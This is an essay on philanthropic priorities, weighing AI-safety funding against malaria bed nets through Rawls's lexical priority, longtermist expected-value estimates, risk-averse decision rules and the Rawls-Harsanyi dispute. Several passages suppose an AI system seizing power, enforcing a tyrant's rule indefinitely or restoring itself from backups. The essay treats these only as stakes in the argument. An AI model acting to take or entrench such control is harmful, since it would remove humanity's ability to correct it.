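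If a funder gives safety strict priority, welfare would in practice affect her choices only when two safety grants promised exactly the same reduction in risk and one of them also helped poor people. In principle, she could also fund welfare if safety ran out of useful grants, but she would have to be certain that another dollar for safety was useless, since even a tiny chance of reducing the risk would take priority. Coefficient Giving's shortage of grantmakers shows that a safety budget can be hard to spend in a given year, but she could save the money for later safety work or use it to recruit more grantmakers.

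By the same reasoning, a funder whose first goal is to make the worst-off as well off as possible will have nothing left for AI safety.

### How strict priority differs from a very large weight

Lexical priority differs from a very large weight. In the logarithmic model, even a weight of 0.999999 on AI safety leaves welfare $100.

With constant returns, however, a weight of 0.99 on safety already sends everything to safety, as lexical priority would, so the two funders' accounts would look the same. If nets became more than 99 times as effective while safety grants stayed the same, the funder with the weight would move all her money to nets, while the funder with the lexical ranking would keep funding only safety, however effective nets became. One way to find out which view a funder holds is therefore to ask how effective the alternative would have to be for her to switch, since a funder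 who can name a figure is using a weight.

Rawls mentions in a footnote that a continuous value function generally cannot represent a lexical order. The proof is short. Let *V*(*x*, *y*) be the value of achieving *x* units of safety and *y* units of welfare. Safety comes first, so any gain in safety, however small, outweighs 100 units of welfare:

*V*(*x* + *ε*, 0) > *V*(*x*, 100) for every *ε* > 0.

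Welfare does count when safety is equal, so

*V*(*x*, 100) > *V*(*x*, 0).

If *V* is continuous, *V*(*x* + *ε*, 0) approaches *V*(*x*, 0) as *ε* shrinks towards zero. But *V*(*x* + *ε*, 0) always stays above *V*(*x*, 100), so *V*(*x*, 0) cannot be lower than *V*(*x*, 100), which contradicts the second line.

Even a *V* that jumps cannot represent strict priority. Each level of safety *x* would need its own stretch of the number line, from *V*(*x*, 0) to *V*(*x*, 100), with no overlap between stretches. Every stretch would contain at least one fraction, but a continuous scale has more levels than there are fractions, so the stretches cannot all fit.

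The proof assumes that safety gains can be as small as one likes. Suppose instead that the funder can detect changes in risk only in steps of 1 in a billion, and that her whole budget would avert at most 24,000 deaths if spent on nets. Then she can reproduce a lexical ranking exactly by valuing each step at 24,001 deaths averted. But if better measurement lets her detect steps a tenth as large, each smaller step must also be worth 24,001 deaths averted, so a cut of 1 in a billion is now worth about 240,000. The weight on safety grows as measurement improves, even though extinction would be no worse than before.

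A funder with a true lexical ranking therefore has to accept that lowering the risk by one in a trillion is better than preventing 24,000 deaths. Counting only people alive today, that reduction would prevent less than a hundredth of one expected death. Most people who say that safety comes first would probably not accept this, in which case they give safety a very large but finite weight.

Rawls faced a similar objection to giving priority to the worst-off. Under the difference principle, whether the better-off may gain a billion dollars could depend on whether the poorest gain or lose a penny. He answered that such choices don't arise in real societies, because his other principles and a competitive economy keep the gains of different groups from differing so much. He added that institutions can't divide benefits among people in every possible combination.

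That is a fair reply for a theory about constitutions, but it helps a foundation much less, because a grant budget is that kind of substance. The funder can move the last dollar from bed nets to a safety project that achieves almost nothing.

### Hart's objection and Rawls's replies

In a 1973 review of Rawls's book, Hart argued that Rawls had not properly explained why liberty should come first. Rawls derives his principles from a thought experiment, the original position, in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it or what they will want from life. Hart pointed out that some of them might turn out to care little about their political rights, and might happily accept a more authoritarian government for a while if it made everyone much richer. It isn't obvious why people who don't know their own preferences should forbid that exchange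 in advance.

Cooter (1989), in *Rawls's Lexical Orderings are Good Economics*, notes that Rawls rules out trading a higher-priority good for a lower-priority one, however small the sacrifice or large the benefit, and that studies of consumer demand do not find preferences like this. Consumer demand is weak evidence about justice, since many people would refuse to sell their vote at any price. The evidence about safety is more troubling for strict priority, because people accept slightly more dangerous jobs for higher pay, and economists use such choices to estimate the value of a statistical life. So most people do not give even their own survival lexical priority. They might still want the public to treat extinction differently, because one person's death leaves everyone else alive.

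Rawls agreed that Hart had found a real gap and tried to fill it. He said that the priority of liberty rests on a view of citizens as free and equal persons, as well as on what it would be rational for people to want. Such persons can revise their aims in life and have a strong interest in keeping that ability. Someone who sees herself in this way won't trade the ability for more income.

Rawls also made what Robert Taylor calls the "self-respect argument" in *The Priority of Liberty*. Equal liberties give every citizen the same public standing. Income can't do this, because one person can rise in the income ranking only if somebody else falls. A society that let people trade away some of their liberty would publicly mark them as inferior.

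He also limited the priority in two ways:

- It applies only under "reasonably favorable conditions", where a society could make the liberties effective if it had the political will. That depends on its culture, its skill in running institutions and its wealth, which "need not be especially high". Where the conditions are missing, a society may restrict liberties only as far as this helps to bring the conditions about.
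- Basic material needs can come first. People's interest in liberty takes control only after they have reached a certain level of "needs and material wants".

These limits make the ranking much easier to accept, but they weaken the case for making it strict. Once people have met their basic needs, extra wealth matters less to them, so a society that gave liberty a large but finite weight would refuse nearly all the same trades of liberty for wealth. Strictness mainly adds clarity. Rawls thought it easier to see when someone has violated equal liberty than to work out whether unequal treatment raises total welfare, and citizens can rely on a rule that nobody may revise whenever the welfare calculations change.

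Little of this defence applies to AI safety. Reducing the chance of a catastrophe does not give citizens equal standing, and the reduction is much harder to observe than a stolen vote. A supporter of strict priority for safety would need other arguments, such as that survival is a precondition for everything else people value, but that argument also supports giving a bed net to a child at risk of malaria.

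The exception for basic needs is also awkward for safety first. Rawls meant the conditions within one society, so he can't be cited in support of a worldwide minimum. But a funder who copied the structure of his theory would put a basic minimum for the worst-off first, then a safety target, and then any goal that can absorb unlimited money. If the worst-off are drawn from everyone alive, she would use up her $100 million before reaching the safety target, even though a basic minimum can in principle be fully met. The mosquito nets for the DRC alone cost nearly three times her budget, and they are one kind of protection in one country.

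### Can anyone say when AI is safe enough?

A safety target makes room for welfare only if the funder can afford to reach it. In the example, small changes in the numbers make a large difference:

| Starting risk (per billion) | Target (per billion) | Cost of target ($ million) | Safety / welfare ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 60 | 60 / 40 |
| 10 | 4 | 79 | 79 / 21 |
| 10 | 3 | 104 | 100 / 0, target missed |
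| 20 | 5 | 120 | 100 / 0, target missed |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 / 100 |

If the funder sets the target herself, she can choose whichever target produces the split she wants. Setting a target of 5 instead of 4 frees $19 million for welfare, and the natural way to defend that choice is to point to what $19 million can do for poor people. But that defense balances the two goals by intuition, which Rawls introduced lexical order to avoid, and it leaves the target as unexplained as the weight it replaced.

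She could instead base the target on a comparison that doesn't depend on her budget, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission did for reactors in 1986. Its goal was that reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the average nearby resident's risk of sudden accidental death. A similar target for AI would at least be public and open to argument. Rawls similarly leaves the details of liberties to constitutional conventions and legislatures that know the facts of their society. But the reactor limit concerns deaths that leave the rest of society intact. People may reasonably demand a much lower limit for a risk that could kill everyone, and they can't work out how much lower from the comparison with accidents.

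Applying a risk target also requires measuring the risk. The survey that Jones cites put it at 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. If the target were 5%, the world would already have met it under one wording but would still have to halve the risk under the other. No reasonable funder would let the wording of a survey question decide where all her money goes.

A list of safeguards might be a more practical way to define the goal than a probability. A funder could count the goal as met once every company that trains the most powerful models had passed an independent security audit, tested its models for dangerous behaviour and published the results. Rawls also specified the basic liberties by a list. Outsiders can check whether a company has taken each step, and the list is finite. But giving the list strict priority is not the same as giving safety strict priority. Nobody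 yet knows which safeguards are sufficient, so companies could complete every item and still build something catastrophic.

### Targets that nobody can reach, or that keep moving

The lexical rule can be read in two ways when the safety target is out of reach. In the third row of the table, the funder has $100 million but needs $104 million to meet the target. If the target still applies, she spends everything on safety and misses it. If an impossible target "does not apply", she gives everything to welfare. Under the second reading, another $4 million from a second donor would move her whole $100 million from welfare to safety, which seems hard to justify when partial progress on safety also has value.

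Rawls's treatment of liberty favours the first reading. A society that can't yet establish the basic liberties must still work towards the conditions in which it can. For safety, that would mean paying to train researchers or to develop better ways of measuring risk. This could be worthwhile and still take the whole budget for decades. A funder could avoid that by limiting the time or money she gives to preparation, but she would then be weighing safety against other uses again.

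The target may also become more expensive. If more capable AI systems raise the starting risk from 10 to 20 in a billion, the cost of reaching 5 rises from $60 million to $120 million, and the $40 million for welfare disappears. Safety research could instead make each reduction cheaper. A goal can be satiable even if keeping it met requires continued spending, as it does with free elections. Welfare gets something each year as long as staying at the target costs less than the annual budget.

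How strict the target is also depends on the period it covers. A limit of 1 in 1,000 per year allows a total risk of about 9.5% over a century, since 1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095. A limit on the total risk over all future time is much more demanding. The annual risk would have to keep falling towards zero, and the funder could never be sure that she had done enough.

People can also make the safety goal harder to meet by adding to what counts as safety. Rawls advised keeping the list of basic liberties short, because each addition weakens the protection of the most essential ones and brings back the balancing problems that the ranking was meant to avoid. AI safety has no settled boundary, as the treatment of biosecurity shows. If a funder gives it strict priority and then adds cybersecurity, misinformation and lost jobs, she may turn a goal she could have met into one that uses up her whole budget.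 The extra items may deserve money, but she could fund them without giving them the strict priority over the worst-off that she gives to preventing extinction.

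## Should reducing existential risk take priority over everything else?

The best-known case for putting existential risk first is that the future could contain so many people that even a tiny cut in the chance of losing it does more good than any other use of money. This argument does not rely on lexical priority, so a funder who accepts it can put a finite value on bed nets and still buy almost none.

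### From the size of the future to a single priority

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from a different worry in *Astronomical Waste* (2003). He argued that each year humanity delays settling space, it loses lives that the energy of uninhabited stars could have supported. He supposed that our supercluster of galaxies has about 10^13 stars and that ten billion people could live around each. On those figures, humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives with every second of delay.

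Bostrom concluded that standard utilitarians should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of speeding up technology. Galaxies last for billions of years, so delaying technology by a few decades loses a minute fraction of the possible future value, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so he judged that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

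He later put this as a rule, maxipok: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. To get from the size of the future to this rule, one needs at least five premises:

1. The future could contain vastly more people than are alive now.
2. Those people's lives count as much as ours, and it is a loss if they never exist.
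3. Money spent now can lower the chance of losing that future.
4. A funder should choose whatever has the highest expected value, which is the value of each possible result multiplied by its probability and added up.
5. Nothing else she could fund would improve the far future as much.

Without the last premise, the argument supports work on the far future in general, and preventing catastrophe is only one kind of it.

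### One estimate worked through

In *The case for strong longtermism*, Greaves and MacAskill (2021) quantify most of these premises. Strong longtermism is the view that effects on the far future matter most in the most important decisions. They define the far future as starting about a century from now, and they claim that the best uses of money do much more good after that point than before it.

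"The Case for Strong Longtermism" uses bed nets as its benchmark for the near future, at $4,000 per life saved, or 0.025 lives per $100. For the far future, it uses three estimates of how many people are still to come. The smallest, 10^14, assumes that humanity stays on Earth and lasts about a million years, like a typical mammal species, with ten billion lives per century. A one-in-a-billion chance of filling the solar system would be enough for the middle estimate, 10^18. The paper's main estimate is 10^24, which it considers a minimum for any reasonable view, because even a small chance of settling the galaxy pushes the average far higher.

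They then assume at least a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction this century, and that $1 billion of careful spending would prevent at least 1% of those catastrophes:

0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000.

A gift of $100 is a ten-millionth of $1 billion, so it lowers the risk by 1 in a trillion. If 10^14 people are still to come, that is worth 100 lives. They make similar calculations for pandemics and asteroids:

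| Lives saved per $100 | 10^14 future people | 10^18 | 10^24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 100 | 1 million | 1 trillion |
| Pandemic prevention | 0.02 | 200 | 200 million |
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | 0.00003 | 0.3 | 300,000 |
| Bed nets | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |

On the smallest estimate, only AI safety beats the nets.

### A rule of thumb that empties the welfare budget

Bostrom offered maxipok as a rule of thumb, not a lexical ranking, and a funder who uses these calculations can work out exactly how effective welfare spending would have to be for her to switch to it. With 10^14 future people, bed nets would have to save one life per dollar. With 10^18, they would have to save 10,000 lives per dollar, and with 10^24, ten billion, which is more people than are alive. No welfare programme could do that, so on the main estimate she would give everything to AI safety.

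Diminishing returns leave a little for welfare. Suppose a dollar for safety does 4,000 times as much good as a dollar for nets when both get the same amount, as on the smallest estimate. If returns then diminish logarithmically, the best split of $100 million gives welfare $25,000. If they diminish faster (*r* = 2 in the two-goal model), welfare gets $1.6 million. On the middle estimate, welfare gets $2.50 with logarithmic returns and about $16,000 with the faster rate. Rawls warned about strict rankings, but a large enough finite weight has almost the same effect on a budget.

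### Does the money lower the risk?

Asteroids are the easiest case to check. By 2012, NASA's Spaceguard Survey had cost $71 million and tracked more than 90% of the near-Earth asteroids at least a kilometre wide. Even so, to estimate how much this reduced extinction risk, Greaves and MacAskill have to assume that a 10-kilometre asteroid impact would have a 1% chance of killing everyone, and that advance warning would reduce this chance by a twentieth.

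In "The Case for Strong Longtermism", Greaves and MacAskill concede that there is "no hard quantitative evidence" for AI safety. They deliberately set the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, far below AI researchers' median estimate of 5% or 10%. They rely on their own judgement for the claim that $1 billion would prevent 1% of these catastrophes.

Greaves and MacAskill could be wrong by a lot and still be right to rank AI safety above bed nets. On the smallest estimate of the number of future lives, bed nets do more good only if spending $1 billion on AI safety lowers the risk by less than 1 in 400 million. They describe one such case, in which the risk from AI is only 0.001% and $1 billion removes only 0.001% of it. They call that combination of beliefs unreasonable, though they admit the point is contentious.

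The field has also grown. They wrote when Coefficient Giving was spending less than $30 million a year on AI risk, and they say the problem's neglect is crucial to their argument. If returns are logarithmic, an increase in annual spending from $30 million to $1 billion makes the next dollar about a thirtieth as valuable, which cuts a 4,000-fold lead over nets to about 120-fold. So growth alone is unlikely to put nets ahead.

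A mistake about whether the spending reduces or increases risk would matter more. Safety research can also make models stronger, as Gan points out, and stronger models may be more dangerous. If $1 billion prevented catastrophe in 1% of the bad scenarios but caused new catastrophes equal in number to 0.9% of those scenarios, nine-tenths of the benefit would disappear. If the new catastrophes equaled 1.1%, the spending would do net harm, and that harm would increase with the number of people the future could hold.

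Greaves and MacAskill reply that it would be "overly pessimistic" to think that safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They add that a society unsure what to fund could pay for research on that question or save its money until the answer is clearer. That is a good reason not to give up on improving the far future, but it doesn't support the particular grants available today. Greaves and MacAskill also imagine medieval longtermists who would have paid to spread Christianity, perhaps by force, and who had never thought of the benefits of science.

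### Do future people count as much as the living?

If only the eight billion people alive today count, $100 for AI safety saves 0.008 lives on Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, about a third of what bed nets save. If the risk is 5% rather than the 0.1% they assume, it saves 0.4 lives, 16 times as many as bed nets. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that the interests of people alive today are enough to justify preventing catastrophes. But anyone who thinks the risk is small has to count future people too for the argument for AI safety to work.

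Discounting future lives removes most of their value. Suppose a life next year counts for 1% less than a life this year simply because it comes later. A population that adds 100 million lives a year for a million years is then worth about 10 billion lives today, down from 10^14. At that rate, AI safety spending saves the equivalent of 0.01 lives per $100, which is less than bed nets save. Greaves and MacAskill accept that even a modest discount of this kind defeats their argument. They reply that hardly any moral philosopher would apply one, since a person's suffering is no less bad for happening later. Economists are more divided, with 38% agreeing with a zero rate in a survey of specialists in discounting.

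The view that nobody is wronged by never being born is harder to dismiss. On "person-affecting" views like this, extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the absence of later generations is not a further loss. Bostrom estimated that extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of the six billion people then alive, a loss he put in the same "big ballpark" as poverty, hunger and disease. On these views, reducing existential risk would be very important but "not completely dominating", and where to give would depend on detailed comparisons.

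He then tried to restore the priority of reducing existential risk. If there is even a 1% chance that some people alive today will live long enough to enjoy the resources of space, the stakes for them could be astronomical too. But those people also need the technology to arrive before they die, so this version of the argument has to weigh safety against speed.

Greaves and MacAskill give a different reply, which applies to AI but not to asteroids. An AI system that took power, or a dictator who used AI to stay in power, might rule over an enormous population for as long as civilisation lasts. Safety work that prevented this would improve lives that will exist anyway, which most person-affecting views count as a gain. But the reply covers only some catastrophes. If an AI system killed everybody and left behind only machines that feel nothing, there would be no future lives to improve.

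Even if helping the far future does more good, a funder may have no duty to do it. Greaves and MacAskill argue that people ought to choose a near-best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is small and the choice breaks no serious moral rule. Some philosophers object that tiny benefits to a huge number of people shouldn't outweigh a large benefit to one. On Greaves and MacAskill's numbers, $100 million for safety lowers each person's risk by 1 in a million, while the DRC grant averts one death for roughly every 1,400 nets.

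In reply, they give the example of a Briton deciding whether to fight in the Second World War, who would also have had only a tiny effect on any other individual but may still have had a duty to go. They concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves passing up the chance to save many identified people. That concession matters less for a funder choosing between nets and AI safety than it would for a hospital, because the funder doesn't know which children the nets would save.

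### Should a tiny chance of a vast gain decide?

Suppose you can either save a thousand people for certain or take a one-in-a-trillion chance of saving a quintillion. The gamble has a thousand times the expected value, but it will almost certainly save no one. Philosophers call a decision rule fanatical if it always prefers gambles like this once the prize is large enough. Greaves and MacAskill consider fanaticism one of the most plausible ways their argument could fail.

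They reply that the chances in the AI case are not that small. By their estimate, $1 billion has a 1-in-100,000 chance of averting catastrophe. People wear helmets to guard against smaller risks, since cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. A foundation with $100 million would have roughly a one-in-a-million chance of averting catastrophe, while a person giving $10,000 might have one in ten billion. They think the objection may have some force for the individual but not for society.

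The helmet comparison shows that a one-in-a-million chance is worth some attention. But wearing a helmet takes little sacrifice, so the comparison doesn't show that such a chance should outweigh about 24,000 deaths that bed nets would almost certainly avert. It also doesn't justify relying on the main estimate of 10^24 future people, which depends on small chances of settling space. A funder who is uneasy about fanaticism could use the smallest estimate, which assumes that nobody leaves Earth and still favors safety by a factor of 4,000.

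Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas found that avoiding fanaticism altogether has serious drawbacks. Suppose you can trade a certain, modest benefit for a slightly lower chance of a much larger one, say a 99% chance of ten times as much, and can then repeat the trade. Each step looks worth taking, but after 2,000 of them the chance of getting anything is about 2 in a billion. To stop earlier, you have to refuse some step no matter how large the new prize is. You would then prefer, say, a 50% chance of one prize to a 49.5% chance of a prize a billion times as good. Both positions are hard to accept. The result makes it harder to ignore small chances on principle, but it doesn't show that the chances in this case are as large as Greaves and MacAskill think.

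### What a cautious funder should choose

Many sensible people would take 49 of something good for certain over a 50% chance of 100, even when each extra unit is worth as much to them as the last. Expected value forbids this. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, keeps the longtermist view of which outcomes are good and replaces only the decision rule. He uses one developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak:

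*V* = *u*₁ + *R*(*p*₂) · (*u*₂ − *u*₁) + *R*(*p*₃) · (*u*₃ − *u*₂) + …

Here *u*₁ is the value of the worst outcome, *u*₂ the next worst and so on, and *p*₂ is the chance of doing at least as well as *u*₂. If *R*(*p*) = *p*, the formula gives ordinary expected value. Pettigrew sets *R*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, which turns 0.5 into about 0.35, so a 50% chance of 100 is worth about as much as a certain 35. He considers this a moderate level of caution.

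He then supposes that the future can go in four ways, and measures value in years of extremely happy human life. The last column follows from his numbers:

| Future | Value | Chance | Weight for a cautious funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy (a billion years) | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.3 in 10 million |
| Mediocre, or happy but shorter | 10^11 | about 99% | about 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | about 1.5% |
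| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1.5 in 10 million |

Preventing extinction makes every other future proportionally more likely, including the long miserable one. By ordinary expected value, this is well worth doing, because the long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the long miserable one. Cutting the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 adds about a billion happy life-years in expectation. The cautious funder gives the miserable future about five times the weight of the happy one, so for her the same cut makes things worse. She should prefer doing nothing to preventing extinction, and should prefer a charity that painlessly ends humanity over either option.

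Pettigrew extends this to funders who don't mind risk themselves. He suggests that a climber roped to seven friends should turn back before a dangerous stretch if three of them would want to, even though she and the other four would go on. Similarly, a funder who makes a choice for everyone should give extra weight to the cautious. He doesn't ask anyone to hasten extinction, and says he doesn't know what conclusion to draw. Many readers will decide that one of the premises about value must be wrong.

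The result depends heavily on the probability of the long miserable future. If that future were ten times less likely than Pettigrew assumes, preventing extinction would again rank first under the same formula. The ranking could also change if the money improves the future as well as prolonging it. At the level of caution in the table, a modest improvement is enough to rank prevention first, though more cautious funders would need a larger one.

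Greaves and MacAskill think that risk aversion strengthens their case, because safety work is insurance against a catastrophe. They say much the same about giving extra weight to the worse off. They disagree with Pettigrew partly about which outcome is the worst. A risk-averse person would try to prevent extinction if that is the worst outcome, but would support whatever makes a billion years of misery less likely if that is the worst. Concern about such misery supports AI safety more than asteroid detection, since an AI system that enforces a tyrant's rule forever could bring it about.

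In Pettigrew's model, funding bed nets ranks above preventing extinction, because nets do a little good for certain without making a miserable future more likely. But it still ranks below hastening extinction. A funder who wants to use his argument to favour the worst-off therefore also needs a moral rule against ending humanity, even painlessly.

### Is preventing catastrophe the only way to help the far future?

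Some of the strongest criticism of maxipok comes from people who agree that the far future matters most. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi ask readers to imagine that terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with engineered viruses. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero, but it would make authoritarian control permanent, which would reduce the value of the whole future by 5%. Someone following maxipok would choose the world government, even though it would lower the expected value of the future.

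They split the benefit of any action *x* into two parts:

Δ*EV* = (*P*ₓ − *P*_b) · *K*_b + *P*ₓ · (*K*ₓ − *K*_b)

*P* is the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, *K* is the expected value of the future if humanity does avoid it, and *b* is the baseline, in which the funder wastes her money. The first part is the gain from making catastrophe less likely, and the second is the gain from making a surviving world better. If a surviving world is worth 100 without the world government and 95 with it, the first part is 0.01 × 100 = 1 and the second is 1 × (95 − 100) = −5, so the world government lowers the expected value of the future by 4.

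An exclusive focus on existential risk would be justified, they argue, if nearly all likely futures were either extremely good or close to worthless, whatever anyone did. They call this claim Dichotomy. If it were true, a funder could do little to improve a surviving world, so the second part of the formula would hardly matter. Bostrom himself wrote that the concept of existential risk is most useful when likely futures fall into two such groups. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons for believing that they do:

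- **Good societies might keep improving until they are nearly ideal.** Future people may also be so rich that they run out of selfish things to buy and spend the rest on doing good. But an immortal dictator could learn what is good and not care, or avoid finding out. Rich people may want to live forever or collect galaxies like stamps, and those who do spend on their ideals may build endless temples to the wrong god.
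- **There may be a ceiling on how good things can get.** A hundred billion happy, free people on an unspoiled Earth may already be close to it, so most futures in which humanity survives would be near the best. However, there seems to be no matching floor, because more suffering always makes a world worse. If Earth alone can nearly reach the ceiling while misery could fill some 10^22 star systems, even a minute chance of the latter makes survival bad in expectation.
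- **The best use of resources may be thousands of times better than almost any other.** In that case, a future that misses it is worth next to nothing by comparison. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of love's ecstasy. On the other hand, people tend to perceive light, sound and weight on a roughly logarithmic scale, which suggests that pleasure may level off too. MacAskill and Assadi are agnostic about this one.

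They also have two objections to Dichotomy in general. First, different groups may divide up space, and if those with good values control 30% of it, the future could be worth about 30% of the best possible future, which is neither extreme. Second, if you are unsure whether futures are all-or-nothing, your overall estimate should give some weight to the values in between.

A defender can answer that the all-or-nothing view deserves more than its share of the weight because far more is at stake if it is true. MacAskill and Assadi reply that this reasoning has no natural stopping point. It would give still more weight to views on which the best futures are a hundred thousand or ten billion times better than ordinary ones, and so would lead back to fanaticism.

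Maxipok could also be right because nothing short of catastrophe has permanent effects; even empires and their laws eventually end. MacAskill and Assadi think advanced AI could change that, since it could enforce a constitution indefinitely and restore itself from backups if its goals began to drift. Settlers might also keep whichever star systems they reach first, because attacking across light-years is so hard. MacAskill and Assadi think something of this kind is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct.

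A supporter of maxipok can still say that a rule of thumb can be useful despite a few exceptions, and that nobody has offered a better one. MacAskill and Assadi suggest focusing on "grand challenges", events where people's decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. They don't estimate what a dollar would achieve on any of them. Their argument shows that lowering existential risk and improving the far future are different goals, and that the first can work against the second. It is much less useful for deciding how a funder should divide her money between the two.

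### Would the worst-off gain anything?

MacAskill and Assadi's examples are limits on computing power that slow AI development, treaties that expire unless countries renew them, legal rights for digital minds and a temporary ban on claiming territory in space. None is a welfare programme for people alive now. In a short version, Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, they add that their argument does not make reducing existential risk any less valuable in absolute terms. If a funder who had given her whole $100 million to preventing catastrophe came to agree with them, she might move part of it to space law, but she would still give nothing to the worst-off.

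Welfare spending could qualify if it had large permanent effects. Greaves and MacAskill think it possible but unlikely that distributing bed nets is the best way to help the far future. It would be a suspicious coincidence if the programme that saves the most children this decade were also the one that does the most for people a million years from now.

A funder could argue otherwise, for example by claiming that healthier and richer countries would have more say when governments write lasting rules for AI or space, and that this would make the rules fairer. But she would then have to choose programmes for their political effects. If training Congolese diplomats gave the DRC more influence than spending the same money on malaria nets there, she should fund the training instead.

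## What follows if the worst-off come first?

Putting the worst-off first often means buying bed nets instead of funding AI safety. But under the strictest version of the idea, a funder would also move money from the nets to anyone even worse off, however little it helped them. Looser versions give the worst-off heavy weight but leave some money for other goals. Either way, the result depends on who counts as worst-off, since a baby who dies in an AI catastrophe loses as much as a baby who dies of malaria.

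### The difference principle and maximin

Rawls's difference principle allows inequalities only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. He measures advantage by "primary goods" such as income and wealth, which people need whatever they want from life, and he compares typical members of large groups. For example, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers if the incentive this creates also raises the workers' prospects. Profits are too high if lower profits would leave the workers better off.

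The difference principle does not require equality. Suppose that a country produces $100 billion a year without taxes, that a tax rate *t* reduces this to $100(1 − *t*) billion, and that all the revenue goes to the worst-off. They receive $100*t*(1 − *t*) billion, which peaks at $25 billion when *t* is 50%. At 60% they would get only $24 billion. The principle therefore supports a 50% rate, which leaves $25 billion for everyone else.

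Rawls argues that the better-off should accept this mainly because of reciprocity. Nobody deserves to be born talented or rich, and nobody could prosper without other people's cooperation. He thought that valuing further gains to the lucky for their own sake would favour them "twice over". Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, explains that in his later defence, Rawls measures everyone's gains relative to an equal division of income and wealth. A billionaire therefore can't complain about having less than he has today, because his present fortune may reflect past injustice.

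Economists often call the difference principle "maximin", short for maximising the minimum, but the name also refers to a rule for making decisions under uncertainty. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, insisted that they are "two very different things". The difference principle concerns the worst-off group, while the decision rule concerns the worst outcome each option could have, whoever suffers it.

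For a funder deciding whether to spend $100 million on bed nets or AI safety, the difference principle seems to favour nets. The maximin decision rule, which compares options by their worst possible outcomes, gives her no reason to choose safety. Extinction is the worst possible outcome of both options, because it could still happen even if she spent the money on safety.

Rawls thought the maximin decision rule suits only unusual situations, in which the chooser has no reliable probabilities, cares little about anything above a guaranteed minimum, and faces alternatives with outcomes she could hardly accept. AI risk fits the first and third conditions fairly well, but not the second, because the money a funder spends guarding against the worst case could have saved children's lives.

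He also showed how the rule fails elsewhere. Suppose one option pays either nothing or a million dollars, and the other pays either a millionth of a dollar or one dollar. Maximin picks the second option, because a millionth of a dollar is more than nothing.

### One patient and the whole budget

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, thought maximin was just as bad in everyday life. In his example, someone is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent one in Chicago, but she would have to fly to Chicago to take it. The plane might crash, so under maximin she must stay in New York, however safe the flight and however good the job, and she could never cross a street either.

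In one of Harsanyi's cases, two patients have pneumonia, and there is enough antibiotic for only one. The first is otherwise healthy and would recover fully. The second has terminal cancer and would gain a few months. The difference principle requires giving the drug to the cancer patient, who is worse off. In another case, a very expensive treatment would slightly help one person with a severe mental disability, but paying for it would deprive some of the most gifted people of higher education. The principle requires paying for the treatment, no matter how many students lose their places.

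Kenneth Arrow (1973) made the same objection in *Some Ordinalist-Utilitarian Notes on Rawls's Theory of Justice*. He described medical treatment that keeps people barely alive, with little satisfaction, and costs so much that it reduces everyone else to poverty. Maximin would apparently require society to adopt it, as long as nobody else ended up worse off than the patients.

This objection also applies to bed nets. Imagine a newborn with an incurable disease who will die within a month, and a treatment that prolongs her life by one day for every $1 million. Most of the children the nets would save would live longer than a month even without them, so they are better off than she is. A funder who gives strict priority to the worst-off individual would spend the whole $100 million on about a hundred more days for the newborn, rather than on nets that would avert up to 24,000 deaths.

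The worst-off can also use up a budget because there are so many of them. If 700 million people live on $700 a year, giving each one more dollar costs $700 million, seven times the budget. In both cases, the top priority is open-ended, which Rawls warned against when ranking principles. He did not rank the difference principle first, but anything ranked below it, including the total sum of advantages, faces the same problem.

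Rawls defended priority for the worst-off partly by appealing to Kant's principle that we should treat people as ends and never merely as means. Harsanyi found this appeal forced. He argued that using somebody as a means is using her body or abilities for other people's purposes, so a hospital that gives a scarce drug to the patient who will benefit more does not use the other patient. And if refusing someone a small benefit did treat her as a mere means, refusing someone a large one would be worse.

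Harsanyi accepted Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing who they will be, but argued that they should choose differently. If there are *n* people, each chooser should assume a 1/*n* chance of being each of them. Her expected well-being is then (*u*₁ + *u*₂ + … + *u*ₙ)/*n*, the average for the society, so she would choose the principles that make this average highest. Rawls replied that the choosers have no evidence for equal chances and shouldn't base a decision that affects their whole lives on that assumption.

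In *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute*, Moehler (2018) argues that Rawls and Harsanyi disagree more about morality than about technical matters. Rawls leaves out probabilities to model autonomy, reciprocity and impartiality, while Harsanyi assumes an equal chance of being anyone to model an impersonal concern for everyone's welfare. If Moehler is right, a funder cannot use a better theory of probability to decide which of them to follow.

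### Why Rawls's reply works better for a tax system than for a grant

Rawls answered that maximin is "a macro not a micro principle". He meant it for a society's basic institutions, not for how a doctor treats patients or a university treats students. In *A Theory of Justice*, he also set health care aside by assuming that everyone's physical and mental needs fall within the normal range.

Harsanyi called it "singularly inept" to reply that the principle of putting the worst-off first isn't meant for small-scale cases. The same choice arises on a large scale. Any health system has to decide whether its staff and drugs should go to the patients who will benefit most or to the sickest, and in a large country that decision affects hundreds of thousands of people. Harsanyi also asked how many people a situation must involve before different moral principles apply, and who sets the number.

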